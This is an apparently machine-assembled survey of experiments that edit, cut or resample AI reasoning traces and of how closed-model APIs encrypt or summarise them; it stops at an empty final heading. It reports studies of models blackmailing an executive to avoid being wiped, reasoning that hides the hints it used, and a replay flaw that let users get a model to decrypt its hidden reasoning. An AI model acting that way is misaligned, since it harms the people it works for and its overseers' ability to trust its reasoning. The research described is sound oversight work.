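# Editing, cutting and prefilling the reasoning of closed AI models: what their APIs allow

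## Reasoning traces, API requests and the ways to intervene on a trace

A reasoning model is a large language model that writes out its working before it gives an answer. This working, called a reasoning trace or chain of thought, is ordinary text. According to *Thinking*, Anthropic's guide for developers who use its Claude models, Claude uses the trace to restate the problem, try things out, check intermediate results and drop approaches that fail. A language model produces text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time and computes each token from the text before it, so when the model starts its answer, the trace is already part of its input.

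Some developers publish their models' weights, the numbers that make up the trained network. Anyone with suitable hardware can run such an open model and rewrite its reasoning trace at will. Anthropic's Claude, OpenAI's GPT and Google's Gemini are closed, and outsiders reach them through an application programming interface (API), which lets one program send requests to another. As of December 2026, these APIs return the reasoning in encrypted form, sometimes with a readable summary. An ordinary caller (the person or program sending the request) cannot read the raw trace, the text as the model wrote it.

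### Why researchers change a trace

Reading a trace does not establish whether the model's answer depended on it, because the model could reach the answer by some internal route and write a plausible derivation alongside. The text might look the same in both cases. Researchers therefore run interventional tests, in which they change the trace and measure the effect on what the model does next.

The result matters for supervising AI systems by reading their reasoning. Jia and Mu (2026), in *From Decorative to Load-Bearing*, argue that such monitoring is informative only if the written reasoning constrains the answer. They treat whether the reasoning describes the computation inside the network as a separate, harder question. Editing the text can provide evidence about whether it constrains the answer, but cannot settle whether it describes the computation accurately.

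Suppose a model asked for 17 × 24 writes that 17 × 20 is 340, that 17 × 4 is 68, and that the total is 408. A researcher changes 68 to 58, deletes everything after it and lets the model continue. If the model answers 398, it followed the edited trace by adding 340 and 58. If it answers 408, it either recovered from the error or did not rely on the altered line.

The wording of the continuation can help distinguish the two explanations of 408. A model that writes "wait, 17 × 4 is 68" has corrected itself openly, while one that goes straight to 408 has silently bypassed the edit. Jia and Mu sort their results into error propagation, self-correction and silent bypass. On GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems, they classed 94.5% of the edited runs of a small open model, Gemma-2-9B-IT, as silent bypass. An answer of 408 to such an easy sum would therefore be unsurprising, and would be little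 evidence about harder problems. The 94.5% also depends on how bypass is distinguished from correction. When Jia and Mu reworded the instructions to the language model that classified the runs, the overall share of bypasses among runs without error propagation varied between 4.0% and 89.2%. The number of runs that followed the error did not change.

For the test to be informative, the researcher has to delete everything after the edit, because otherwise the model could copy the old total of 408. The model also has to continue from the edited line within the same response. If the researcher instead puts the edited trace in a new message and asks for the answer, the model can redo the multiplication from the question, which is why Jia and Mu force a direct continuation. A single run proves little, because a model's output is partly random and a weak model may get 17 × 24 wrong without any edit.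 The researcher therefore needs to compare several edited runs with unedited ones.

### Five operations on a trace

Changing a digit is one of five operations that recur in this field. The table applies each of them to the same sum.

| Operation | What the researcher does | With 17 × 24 |
|---|---|---|
| Insert | Adds text that the model did not write | Adds the false claim that every multiple of 24 ends in 6, then checks whether the answer ends in 6 |
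| Alter | Replaces part of what the model wrote | Changes 68 to 58 and looks for 398 |
| Truncate | Removes everything after a chosen point | Keeps only "17 × 20 is 340" and makes the model answer at once; 408 means that it did not need to write the remaining steps |
| Resample | Generates again from a chosen point, many times | Keeps the trace up to 340, runs a hundred continuations and counts how many reach 408 |
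| Swap | Replaces the whole trace with one from another problem or another model | Supplies a trace for 16 × 24, which ends at 384; an answer of 384 came from the trace and not from the question |

Early answering means truncating a trace and making the model answer from what is left. Unlike in the 68-to-58 test, every remaining word is the model's own. A wrong answer after truncation suggests that the missing steps helped the model reach the right one, whereas a wrong answer after an alteration suggests that the model used the false step.

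In practice, researchers combine these operations. von Recum, Girrbach and Akata (2026), in *Are Reasoning LLMs Robust to Interventions on Their Chain-of-Thought?*, cut the traces of nine open models at five points between a tenth and nine tenths of their length. At each cut they changed the trace, for example by adding a fabricated mathematical fact or replacing the last step with an unrelated Wikipedia paragraph. They then sampled eight continuations of each changed trace. Their main measure is whether at least five of the eight end in the right answer, which makes it less sensitive to one unlucky sample.

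Their experiment deliberately leaves out the whole-trace swap, so each model continues only from a trace that it wrote itself. They regard starting a model on misleading reasoning from elsewhere as less realistic and closer to an attack through the prompt. They have a point, because a foreign trace may differ from the model's own in style and length as well as content, and any of these differences could explain a change in the answer. However, a swap puts the whole of the reasoning in conflict with the question, and does so more directly than altering a single step.

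### What a caller sends to a closed model

Most of these operations require the researcher to choose the words in the reasoning and have the model continue from them. Even plain resampling from the middle of a trace requires giving the model the first half. Researchers can do this with an open model by assembling a string of text, but with a closed model it depends on what the API accepts in a request.

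A request has three parts that matter here. The system prompt contains standing instructions, usually from whoever built the application. The tools are descriptions of functions that the model may call, such as a weather lookup. The messages are the conversation, in which user messages alternate with assistant messages, which are the model's side.

The interface is stateless by default, so the server does not carry the conversation over between requests. As Anthropic's *Using the Messages API* explains, the caller sends the full history every time, so a request with a third question also includes the first two questions and their replies. OpenAI likewise treats each text-generation request as independent, but it can also keep the conversation on its own servers, which lets the caller refer to an earlier response by an identifier instead of sending it again.

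Anthropic lets developers write the earlier assistant messages in a conversation's history, so a request may contain a reply that Claude never gave. But the API returns the reasoning behind a reply in an encrypted block, which developers can store and send back, but not write themselves.

The reason for sending such a block to the caller at all is clearest where the model uses tools. A turn is one party's complete contribution to the conversation before the other party takes over, and with tools a single assistant turn can stretch over several requests. Anthropic's *How tool use works* sets out the loop:

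1. The caller sends the question and the list of tools.
2. The model's response stops at a structured request for a tool.
3. The caller's program runs the tool.
4. The caller sends a new request with the original messages, the model's response so far and the tool's output.
5. The model calls another tool, which repeats the cycle, or finishes its answer.

In Anthropic's example, a user asks about the weather in Paris. Claude reasons, calls a weather function, gets back "20°C, sunny" and reports this to the user. This takes two API requests, and the caller sends the tool's output in a user message, but Anthropic counts everything from the first reasoning to the final sentence as one assistant turn. Claude pauses mid-response to call the tool, and the reasoning that led to the call has to be present when it resumes. If the server is stateless, the caller has to send that reasoning back.

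### Prefilling the reasoning and prefilling the answer

A prefill is text that the caller writes as the start of the model's output and the model then continues. The caller can put it in one of two places, and the choice makes a large difference for interventional tests.

For years, developers commonly prefilled the visible answer. In Anthropic's example, the user asks for the Latin for "ant" and offers three options. The caller adds an unfinished assistant message, "The answer is (", and limits the output to one token, so Claude returns only the letter C. Anthropic accepts prefilled answers only on Claude 4.5 and earlier models.

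Prefilling the reasoning means writing the opening of the trace. The caller would supply "17 × 20 is 340, 17 × 4 is 58", and the model would continue reasoning from there. The 17 × 24 test needs this form of prefilling. Early answering on an open model can prefill both the reasoning and the answer. The researcher supplies the shortened trace, closes it with the marker that normally ends the reasoning, and may add the first words of the answer so that the model cannot start thinking again.

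Putting the same false step into the visible answer is a different experiment, because the model then continues a statement it appears to have started making to the user, and it may not have reasoned at all. On older Claude models with a manual thinking setting, the API accepts a request that combines that setting with a prefill but treats thinking as off, so an experimenter could unknowingly measure a model that had not reasoned.

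An invented assistant message earlier in the conversation is also not a prefill. A user message follows it, so the model begins a new response and can work out 17 × 24 again from the question. Jia and Mu designed their test to prevent this.

### Why providers hide the trace, and what encryption does

The providers give several reasons for withholding raw traces. OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024), which introduced the o1 model, cites user experience, competitive advantage and the wish to monitor the model's chain of thought. OpenAI had not trained that chain of thought to comply with policy and did not want to show it directly to users. Anthropic's *Preserved thinking* mainly cites distillation, the training of one model on the outputs of another. Google classifies attempts to make Gemini output its full reasoning as model extraction. Anthropic has also warned that people could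 study a visible thought process to build better jailbreaks, prompts that get around a model's safeguards. A ban on editing also guards against callers who might rewrite a model's reasoning to push it towards unsafe answers.

A provider that hides the trace but makes the caller carry it needs authenticated encryption. This scrambles the text with a secret key, so that nobody without the key can read it, and attaches a tag, a short check value that only a holder of the key can compute. If anyone changes the scrambled text, the tag no longer matches and decryption fails with an error. The caller can therefore return the trace or discard it, but can't read it or alter it unnoticed.

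The cryptographer Matthew Green examined OpenAI's and Anthropic's blocks from the outside in *Let's talk about encrypted reasoning* (2026) and concluded that they appear to be of this kind. The blocks grew and shrank with the amount of thinking, and any change to the encrypted data produced an error. The 17 × 24 test therefore can't be run on them, because the researcher can't find the 68 among the random-looking characters or change it to a 58 without causing an error.

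The tag shows that the provider made the block and that nobody has altered it since, but it does not by itself limit where the block can be used. Green found in May 2026 that both companies accepted replays of intact blocks in different conversations, even from another account. Anthropic describes a related weakness that let a user get Claude to decrypt and print its reasoning by editing the conversation that came before an untouched block.

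A provider needs an extra safeguard to tie a block to the conversation or account it came from. Many encryption schemes let the tag also cover readable data, such as an account number or a record of the preceding messages, so that decryption fails if that data does not match. A provider can also run separate checks when the block is sent back. On its newest models, Anthropic now checks whether everything before the block is unchanged, and on some of them it also checks whether the block was sent by the account that produced it or a linked account.

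## Tests that edit, cut or resample the traces of open models

Most interventional tests on open models derive from four that Lanham, Chen and colleagues ran on a closed model in *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2023). The model was Anthropic's 175-billion-parameter assistant, and all but one of the authors worked at the company.

### The four tests of 2023

That assistant predates reasoning models and had no separate place for its reasoning. Lanham and colleagues prompted it to think step by step, and it wrote an average of four sentences of reasoning in its ordinary reply. A new user message then asked for the single most likely answer. The researchers prefilled the next reply up to an opening bracket and read the probability the model gave each answer letter as the next token. They collected 100 traces per problem on eight multiple-choice tasks, ranging from school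 science to algebra.

For early answering, Lanham and colleagues cut each trace after every sentence, starting with an empty trace, and asked for the answer each time. If the model gives the same answer after one sentence as after four, the last three did not change the outcome. They call such reasoning post-hoc, meaning the model produced it after the conclusion was settled.

They summarise the result as the area over the curve. The curve plots how often the model gives the same answer as with the full trace against the share of the trace that it gets to see. Suppose that four-sentence traces on some task give these figures:

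| Share of the trace kept | 0% | 25% | 50% | 75% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same answer as with the full trace | 40% | 50% | 70% | 90% | 100% |

Joining the points with straight lines gives an area under the curve of 0.25 × (0.45 + 0.60 + 0.80 + 0.95) = 0.70, so the area over it is 0.30. Each trace length gets its own curve, and the task's score is the average area over the curves, weighted by how common each length is. If three quarters of the traces have four sentences and the rest have five, with an area of 0.50 over their curve, the score is 0.75 × 0.30 + 0.25 × 0.50 = 0.35. A score of 0 would mean that cutting the trace never changed the answer.

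The scores ranged from 0.02 on ARC Easy, a set of grade-school science questions, to 0.44 on AQuA, a set of algebra word problems. The reasoning changed the final answer less than 10% of the time on the three lowest-scoring tasks and more than 60% of the time on AQuA. A high score does not mean that the reasoning improved accuracy. LogiQA, a set of logic questions from a Chinese civil service exam, had the second-highest score, 0.26, although reasoning raised accuracy on it by only one percentage point.

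In the added-mistakes test, another language model rewrites one sentence of the trace to contain an error, and the tested model continues from there. In one AQuA problem, 30% of a population own a television and 24% of those own at least four, so the correct answer is 7.2%. When the 24% was changed to 20% in the trace, the model computed 6%, which was not among the options, and chose 4.67%. The scores ranged from 0.07 on ARC Easy to 0.52 on AQuA and ranked the tasks in almost the same order as early answering did. They were higher than the early-answering scores on every task, but part of that difference may be chance, because the model writes the rest of the trace afresh and might have reached a different answer even without the mistake.

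The other two tests check whether a trace could help the model through something other than its visible content. The exact wording might carry information that a human reader would miss, so Lanham and colleagues had a model paraphrase the opening of each trace without seeing the question, then let the tested model continue from the paraphrase. Accuracy stayed close to that of the original traces on almost all tasks. The model might also benefit merely from having more tokens to compute over, so they replaced the whole trace with a string of dots, up to the length of the longest trace collected for the question. The dots did not improve accuracy on any task and lowered it slightly on some.

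Later researchers have adapted the filler test to measure whether a model's answer depends on its trace. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) replaces the trace with a single "..." and counts the reasoning as faithful if the answer changes. This version is close to early answering with an empty trace, and it no longer tests whether extra computation helps.

Lanham and colleagues also compared models of different sizes, measuring only how often the answer changed without the reasoning. On seven of the eight tasks, a model with 13 billion parameters changed its answer more often than the one with 175 billion. On addition problems, the models depended less on their reasoning as the sums got easier or the models got larger. Testing a strong model on problems it can solve without writing anything will therefore mostly show that the trace does not matter. Lanham and colleagues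 could not check any of their results against the model's internal process, and they regard each test as ruling out one way a trace might mislead.

### Resampling from every sentence

Early answering can miss sentences that matter. A model may decide on a method in its tenth sentence and carry out the calculation in its fiftieth. If the researcher cuts the trace after the tenth and asks for an answer, the model never does the calculation, so the decision looks unimportant. Bogdan, Macar and colleagues (2025), in *Thought Anchors*, let the model finish reasoning instead.

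They used R1-Distill-Qwen-14B, a small open model that learned to reason from the outputs of a larger one, DeepSeek-R1. From a set of competition mathematics problems they picked ten that it solves between 25% and 75% of the time, and generated one correct and one incorrect trace for each. The traces averaged 144 sentences. For each sentence Sᵢ, the procedure is as follows:

1. Keep the trace up to the sentence before Sᵢ and let the model continue 100 times. Each run begins with a replacement sentence Tᵢ and ends in some answer A′.
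2. Keep the trace up to and including Sᵢ and run another 100 continuations, which end in answers A.
3. From the first set, drop the runs in which Tᵢ means much the same as Sᵢ. The researchers judge this with an embedding model, which turns sentences into vectors so that similar meanings lie close together.
4. Compare the two distributions of answers.

The result is the sentence's counterfactual importance:

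importance(Sᵢ) = D_KL[ p(A′ | Tᵢ ≉ Sᵢ) ‖ p(A) ]

Here p(A) is the distribution of answers with the sentence in place, and p(A′ | Tᵢ ≉ Sᵢ) is the distribution when the model wrote something with a different meaning instead. D_KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero for identical distributions and grows as they become more different. Suppose 80% of runs end in 408 and 20% in 398 with the sentence in place, but 50% end in each without it. The importance is then 0.5 × ln(0.5/0.8) + 0.5 × ln(0.5/0.2), or about 0.22.

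Step 3 matters because a model often writes nearly the same sentence again. Those runs show little about what happens without the sentence, so including them would make an important sentence seem to have little effect.

Bogdan and colleagues compared this measure with forced answering, in which they stopped the model after each sentence and made it give an answer, also 100 times. Forced answering gave the highest importance to sentences that carry out calculations. Under resampling, the highest scores went to sentences that set a plan or express uncertainty, including those in which the model backtracks. These findings are compatible because a calculation changes what the model would answer at that moment, even though an earlier decision may already have made the calculation almost certain.

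As a check, the researchers also blocked the model's attention to one sentence at a time and measured how its predictions for later sentences changed. The results correlated positively with those from resampling in 19 of 20 traces, but the average correlation was weak, at 0.20. Blocking attention requires access to the network, while resampling requires only the ability to continue from a partial trace.

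Resampling takes a lot of compute. The runs that start after one sentence also serve as the runs without the next sentence, so 100 runs per position are enough, but an average trace of 144 sentences still needs about 14,400 runs. The study also covers only ten problems, chosen because their outcome was uncertain. On a problem that the model always solves, every sentence would score close to zero.

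### Hand-written edits and resampled ones

A model may also restate a deleted idea later in the trace. If a researcher removes "17 × 4 is 68" and the model writes the same line three sentences later, the answer will not change, even if it depends on that step. In *Thought Branches*, Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025) therefore resample repeatedly. After each round, they find the sentence in the new text that most closely matches the deleted one and, if it is similar enough, resample from there. A sentence's resilience is the number of rounds it takes until the idea no longer reappears. They compute the sentence's importance only from runs in which the idea never reappears.

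Macar and colleagues applied this to a fictional scenario in which a model working as a company's email assistant learns that it is about to be wiped and that the executive in charge is having an affair. The model sometimes resorts to blackmail. They took 20 blackmail traces from each of four open models and ran 100 continuations per sentence. Under the simpler measure from *Thought Anchors*, all types of sentence looked about equally important. When they required that the removed idea not return later in the trace, planning sentences stood out as more important. Statements such as "My primary goal is survival" had almost no effect (a divergence of about 0.001 to 0.003) and disappeared after one to four rounds of resampling. They take this as a sign that the survival statements justify the decision more than they drive it, but not as proof that self-preservation plays no part.

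Their second experiment is relevant to every test that inserts text. They call an edit on-policy if the model could plausibly have written it at that point, and off-policy otherwise. In the blackmail scenario and a similar one about whistleblowing, they inserted sentences expressing doubt, ethical concern, a pause or some other reason to reconsider. They wrote the off-policy sentences by hand or took them from another model or a different trace of the same model. To get on-policy sentences, they had the model continue from the insertion point many times and kept the sentences with the intended meaning.

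The hand-written, off-policy sentences barely changed the rates of blackmail and whistleblowing. The resampled ones had much larger effects and in some cases eliminated the behaviour. Macar and colleagues also checked what happened immediately after each insertion. In the blackmail scenario, the model ignored the insertion in 24.5% of cases with hand-written sentences and 11.4% with resampled ones. It visibly changed its plan at similar rates, 64.7% and 67.4% respectively. Final behaviour therefore differed much more than the next few lines did, which suggests that many models changed their plan briefly after a hand-written sentence and then returned to the old one.

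A hand-written edit that has no effect is weak evidence that its content doesn't matter, because the model may have ignored the sentence for not fitting its context. Resampling avoids this problem but limits the researcher to sentences the model generates by itself. A resampled sentence is also likely to suit its context in several ways, so comparing it with a hand-written one does not show whether style or relevance makes the difference.

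Off-policy text can change behaviour when it is used to steer a model. *Thought Editing*, a post on the forum LessWrong, compares ways of inserting steering text into a trace while the model is still writing it. Inserting the text at random points generally worked best across five settings, including blackmail. A developer who wants less blackmail only needs text that reduces it, whereas Macar and colleagues wanted to know what a given thought contributes to the model's own reasoning.

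*Thought Branches* also uses a form of the swap operation. The researchers took traces that a model had written after seeing a hint to a wrong answer and gave increasingly long portions of them to the same model without the hint. The share of hinted answers rose gradually as the portions got longer, so the hint's influence in these traces was spread over many sentences.

### Recovery from inserted errors

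Several studies from 2026 insert a fault into a trace and count how often the model still reaches the right answer. In the largest, by von Recum and colleagues, nine models produced about 2.9 million continuations of edited traces in mathematics, science and logic. Of the seven edits used, two keep the content correct (a paraphrase of everything so far, or one step written by another model) and two add noise (random characters, or a Wikipedia paragraph). The other three insert a wrong step, a fabricated fact or the opening of a trace about an unrelated topic.

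In most conditions the models recovered almost every time. The smallest model, with 1.5 billion parameters, did worst, and early edits did more damage than late ones. The strongest models stayed above 99% after five wrong steps in a row. But the test used only problems that every model had already solved, so a model that ignored the damaged trace and started again from the question would also have scored well.

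The wording after the edit gives some idea of how the models recover. Another language model classified the 20 sentences after each edit as expressing doubt or not. In unedited traces, about 15% of sentences expressed doubt. After an edit the share jumped, most of all after noise and false statements, then returned to normal within about five sentences. To test whether doubt causes recovery, the researchers added the word "Wait" after the edit on the logic problems. When the edit inserted the start of an unrelated trace a tenth of the way in, adding "Wait" raised the share of problems on which most continuations were correct by 20.5 percentage points. When the edit inserted a wrong step at the same point, the gain was only 0.9 points. Forcing doubt thus helps when the trace has switched to another topic, but does little when the model would have caught the error anyway.

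Paraphrasing did the most consistent harm, although it leaves the content intact. It cut the share of sentences expressing doubt to about 7%, and the models continued in the same confident style. Seven of the nine models wrote shorter traces, and accuracy fell. Lanham and colleagues saw no such loss, but their traces were a few sentences long, while those of reasoning models have many steps and frequent self-correction. The result also makes paraphrasing harder to use as a test for hidden information, because a drop in accuracy may come from losing phrases such as "wait" and "let me check" rather than a coded message.

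Recovery also takes extra text, which a count of correct answers doesn't measure. After an inserted Wikipedia paragraph, QwQ-32B, one of the strongest of the nine models, wrote so much more reasoning that its trace grew by 167% on average, compared with 16% after a wrong step.

In a side experiment, von Recum and colleagues edited traces at 30% of their length and gave them to a different model to finish. When QwQ-32B took over from the 1.5-billion-parameter model, it got most continuations right on 97.1% of problems. The small model did so on 67.1% with QwQ-32B's opening and 65.3% with its own. The finishing model's ability therefore mattered far more than the quality of the opening, at least at that early point.

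Smaller models without long-form reasoning training look much less robust. *Language Models Steer on Injected Uncertainty Tokens* (2026) covers 27,568 altered continuations from four open instruction-tuned models, three of them with 7 or 8 billion parameters. The models solved fewer than 40% of the problems even when told where the error was. Inserted expressions of uncertainty did steer them away from faulty paths, so the researchers concluded that the models mainly fail to notice their errors while reasoning. The success rate is not directly comparable with that reported by von Recum and colleagues, who had excluded every problem that any of their models failed.

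A correct final answer is also not enough to tell whether the model repaired the trace or bypassed it, a distinction that Jia and Mu draw. *Decoding the Critique Mechanism in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) inserts an arithmetic error, such as 3 + 4 = 6, at the start of the reasoning and compares both the continued reasoning and the final answer with the correct solution. This distinguishes correct answers where the trace fixes the error from those where it never does.

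Saffarini's *Decorative Chain-of-Thought* tests eleven frontier models with four types of error in the reasoning: a changed calculation, a reversed logical step, a swapped fact and a deleted step. As a further control, it asks the model to repeat the corrupted reasoning. In about a fifth of trials, the model could do so but its answer stayed the same. The control makes it less likely that the model had simply missed the change. The model may still have noticed the error and silently worked around it, which is desirable, even if it makes the written trace a poor guide to the answer.

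### Whether models notice the edits

A model that recognises that someone has changed its reasoning may also behave differently because it suspects a test. Wang, Mahajan and colleagues raise this concern in *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models* about safety studies in general, many of which write part of the model's side of a conversation.

Napa, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Can Reasoning Models Detect Changes to their Chains of Thought?*, tested four large open models: GPT-OSS-120B, Kimi K2.5, DeepSeek V3.2 and Qwen3-235B. Their questions came from GPQA-Diamond (graduate-level science), MMLU-Pro (a broad set of difficult exam questions) and the 2025 AIME mathematics competition. They used six kinds of edit:

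- inserting one irrelevant step
- deleting one step
- deleting the second half of the trace
- paraphrasing one step
- paraphrasing the whole trace
- replacing the trace with another model's trace for the same problem

Without a warning, the models did no better than chance, so the researchers included one in the main experiments. They told the model that someone had access to its chain of thought and might or might not have changed it. Half of the traces contained an edit, so guessing would be right 50% of the time. In one condition, the model received a finished trace and said in its visible answer whether the trace had been edited. In the other, it received half a trace, completed the reasoning and was supposed to point out any tampering as it went.

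Even with the warning, accuracy was only modestly above 50%, often not by a statistically significant margin. When the second half of the trace was missing, most results on GPQA-Diamond and MMLU-Pro were still indistinguishable from guessing. The models did not do significantly better on their own traces than on those of other models, which suggests that they were checking for oddities in general rather than recognising their own style. The AIME results need particular caution because the set has only 30 questions. With one run per question, a score near 50% has a margin of error of about ±18 percentage points.

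In a separate experiment, the researchers told the models what kind of edit had been made and asked them to find it. On MMLU-Pro, the models located an irrelevant inserted step in 42.5% (GPT-OSS-120B) to 89.5% (Qwen3-235B) of cases, but a deleted or paraphrased step in only a few per cent. The inserted step was always the same sentence about the Amazon rainforest, which stands out in a physics problem. In the detection test with half a trace, the researchers also tried a sentence that was related to the problem but did not follow from the previous step, and accuracy fell well below chance.

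The only earlier study was informal. According to Napa and colleagues, Cywiński and others (2025) edited the traces of DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS-120B on mathematics problems and found that the models rarely flagged the edits. The models were more likely to detect an edit that contradicted their instructions or affected a decision.

A model can also react to an edit without suspecting one. In an example from von Recum and colleagues, a model given the start of an unrelated trace followed it briefly, then wrote that it had gone "a bit off track" and returned to the problem, treating the inserted text as its own mistake. For these open models, the main risk of a clumsy edit is therefore that the model will discard it, with a smaller risk that the model will detect the experiment.

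It is unclear whether this holds for Claude, GPT and Gemini. Napa and colleagues suspect that proprietary frontier models would be the best at detecting changes, but had to leave them out because their APIs do not support prefilling the reasoning. The researchers did not need their own hardware for the four open models, because they could prefill the reasoning through OpenRouter, a service that forwards requests to companies hosting the models. Some hosts drop or merge a system message that comes after prefilled text, so the researchers put their instructions in the user message.

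### What the tests require

Every test above begins with a raw trace that the researcher can read. Beyond that, the tests need different combinations of four kinds of access:

- Writing into the reasoning. Added mistakes, paraphrases, filler text and tampering tests all place text there that the model did not write. Early answering on a reasoning model needs it too, to hand back the shortened trace.
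- Continuing from a chosen token. Resampling and error-recovery tests need the model to carry on with the same reasoning from that exact point.
- Many samples. Von Recum and colleagues took 8 per edited trace, and Bogdan and colleagues 100 per sentence. For an answer that the model gives half the time, the standard error is about 18 percentage points with 8 samples and 5 with 100.
- Answer probabilities. Lanham and colleagues read these directly. Where they are unavailable, a researcher can estimate them by sampling the answer repeatedly from the same trace, at a higher cost.

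## What outsiders could read: raw traces, summaries and empty blocks

Outsiders could also read the raw traces of a few closed models, most of them released in the first half of 2025. The providers have since replaced the raw text with summaries, and Anthropic's newer models return no reasoning text unless the caller asks for it.

### From raw text to summaries

OpenAI has hidden the raw reasoning of its models since its first reasoning model, o1, which it introduced on 12 September 2024. At launch it published the preview version's chains of thought on several difficult problems as examples, but users saw only a model-generated summary. OpenAI acknowledged that hiding the raw text had disadvantages and tried to make up for some of them by teaching o1 to repeat useful ideas from its reasoning in its answer. By May 2025, according to a commenter on Google's developer forum, OpenAI's API also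 offered summaries, but only to verified companies.

Google was more open at first. On 19 December 2024, it released a preview of Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking, which it presented as a model that lets people see its thought process. According to Google's developer guide, *Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking*, API callers who set the `include_thoughts` field to true normally received a response in two parts, the thoughts and the answer.

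This lasted less than eight weeks. In *Thoughts are missing (CoT not included anymore)*, a thread on Google's forum, developers reported that the January version of the model had suddenly stopped returning thoughts. One of them sent 100 queries and got no thoughts back. Google replied that it would now show thoughts only in AI Studio, its website for trying out models.

AI Studio still showed the raw text until May 2025, when Google replaced it with summaries at its I/O conference and added the same summaries to the API. Callers had briefly been able to read Flash Thinking's full thoughts through the API before then, although VentureBeat's *Google's Gemini transparency cut leaves enterprise developers debugging blind* describes API access to reasoning as new. In *Massive Regression*, a long forum thread of complaints about the change, Google's product manager Logan Kilpatrick agreed that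 some uses require raw thoughts and said the company could explore bringing them back to AI Studio. Callers can now switch the summaries off, and *Gemini の思考*, the Japanese edition of Google's current guide, says developers should expect some thought blocks without a summary.

Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, returned its thinking in full, except for passages that Anthropic encrypted for safety reasons. Claude 4, released that May, returned summaries instead. Anthropic did not change 3.7 Sonnet, so for a time callers could still read raw thinking from the older model. Anthropic referred the few customers who needed Claude 4's full thinking to its sales team. It now says that no display setting returns the raw trace.

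| Claude models | Thinking text by default | Thinking text on request |
|---|---|---|
| 3.7 Sonnet | Full text | Full text |
| Claude 4 to 4.6 | Summary, with more detail in the first few lines | The same |
| Mythos Preview, Opus 4.7 and 4.8, Claude 5 and later | None | Summary |

According to Anthropic, the main benefit of the empty blocks is that the visible answer starts sooner, because the server does not have to send the thinking first. The caller still pays for the thinking.

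xAI, the company that develops the Grok models, also moved away from raw text. The evidence for the early period comes from a reseller: Oracle's *xAI Grok 3 Mini* describes that model's raw thinking traces as accessible. Grok 4 followed on 9 July 2025, and Willison (2025), in *Grok 4*, noted that users could neither see its reasoning nor turn it off. Grok Code Fast 1, a coding model from late August, came with summaries, according to Oracle's *New Summarized Thinking Traces for xAI Grok Code Fast 1*. For Grok 4.7, xAI's *Reasoning* offers a summary and an encrypted copy of the reasoning.

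### What a summary leaves out

Anthropic summarizes the reasoning with a different model from the one the caller chose, and the thinking model never sees the summary. Kilpatrick described a similar process for Gemini, in which Google produces the summaries after the fact and the model still reasons with its full thoughts. Summarizing therefore affects what a researcher can learn from reading, but not how the model reaches its answer.

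Suppose a model working on 17 × 24 writes that 17 × 4 is 58, notices the slip and changes it to 68. A summary that says "17 × 4 is 68, so the total is 408" is accurate but omits the self-correction. Any study that counts expressions of doubt, like the one by von Recum and colleagues, would miss it if it had only the summary. A sentence in the summary may also correspond to several sentences in the trace or to none in particular, so the summary doesn't reliably show where to cut the trace.

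Readers cannot tell from a summary alone how much of the trace is missing. xAI's sample summary for a projectile problem restates the question, chooses conservation of energy, works out the speed and confirms that the result makes sense, so a reader could easily take it for the raw trace. With Claude, users can estimate the length of the trace by subtracting the answer's tokens from the billed output tokens, because Anthropic charges for the full thinking and not for the summary.

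AI Studio users had seen both forms. In *Massive Regression*, they wrote that the raw thoughts had shown them where Gemini misread a request, so they could correct the misreading in the next prompt. Some valued the thoughts for being blunter than the answer. One described traces in which Gemini noted that the user was wrong but decided to stay positive and polite. Another reported that in Chinese conversations the thinking often disappeared altogether.

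Google accepted that the summaries lacked the depth and nuance that developers needed for debugging. One user complained that the summaries were often wrong because the summarising model misread the reasoning. This is weak evidence, since the user no longer had the raw text to compare them with. For the same reason, an outsider can't show that a given summary is accurate.

Some recent Claude models can write short progress updates for the user between tool calls, and these arrive in their own thinking blocks. If the caller has asked for summaries, nothing distinguishes an update from summarised reasoning. A researcher searching the blocks for admissions could therefore count a sentence that the model wrote to the user. A separate display setting, still in beta, returns only the updates as text, so researchers can at least see what they look like.

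Researchers also cannot count on getting the missing text by asking for it. On several models from Claude Fable 5 onwards, Anthropic may refuse a request for the model to write out its internal reasoning in the answer, and the API labels such a refusal "reasoning_extraction".

### Hint tests on readable traces

*Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (Chen, Benton and colleagues, most of them at Anthropic, 2025) is the best-known study from the period of raw access. It compares what influenced Claude 3.7 Sonnet and the open model DeepSeek R1 with the influences that appear in their traces.

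Each multiple-choice question came in two versions, one plain and one with a hint to a particular answer. One of the six kinds of hint was a remark from the user that a Stanford professor thinks the answer is A. Another was a statement that the model had gained unauthorised access to the system, followed by the answer. The researchers selected the cases in which a model gave the hinted answer only when the hint was present. They then checked the traces for any mention of using the hint, and adjusted the score for switches that would have happened by chance.

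Averaged over the six kinds of hint, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint 25% of the time and DeepSeek R1 39%. For the hint about unauthorised access, Claude mentioned it 41% of the time and R1 19%. Both models mentioned hints less often on the harder questions, from GPQA, than on those from MMLU.

Claude's traces averaged about 2,060 tokens when they left the hint out and 1,440 when they mentioned it, so lack of space does not explain the omissions. In some of the longer traces, the model built an elaborate case for the hinted answer without mentioning the hint.

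Chen and colleagues added a hint to the prompt but did not edit the trace. Comparing answers with and without the hint shows that it affected the answer, and reading the trace shows whether that influence was disclosed. An interventional test would be needed to determine whether the steps in the trace had any effect of their own.

The hints were also easy to use. A model can adopt a professor's opinion without writing out any reasoning, so a low rate of admitting to such hints may be weak evidence about tasks that require long working. Later in 2025, METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, tested this in *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite "Unfaithfulness"* by adapting the design to use clues that took several steps to work out. When a clue was too complex for the model to use without written reasoning, the trace almost always revealed that the model had used it. This is compatible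 with the earlier finding that models often don't mention hints they can use without such reasoning.

Because Claude 3.7 Sonnet returned its thinking in full, any customer could have repeated the Claude half of the original study at the time. With later Claude models, an outsider can still plant the hints and count how many answers switch, but can only check a summary of the thinking for an admission that the model used the hint. If the summary doesn't mention the hint, the outsider can't tell whether the thinking model never wrote about it or the summarising model left it out, so the resulting rate would mix the two cases.

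### Trace-like text from Claude Opus 4.7

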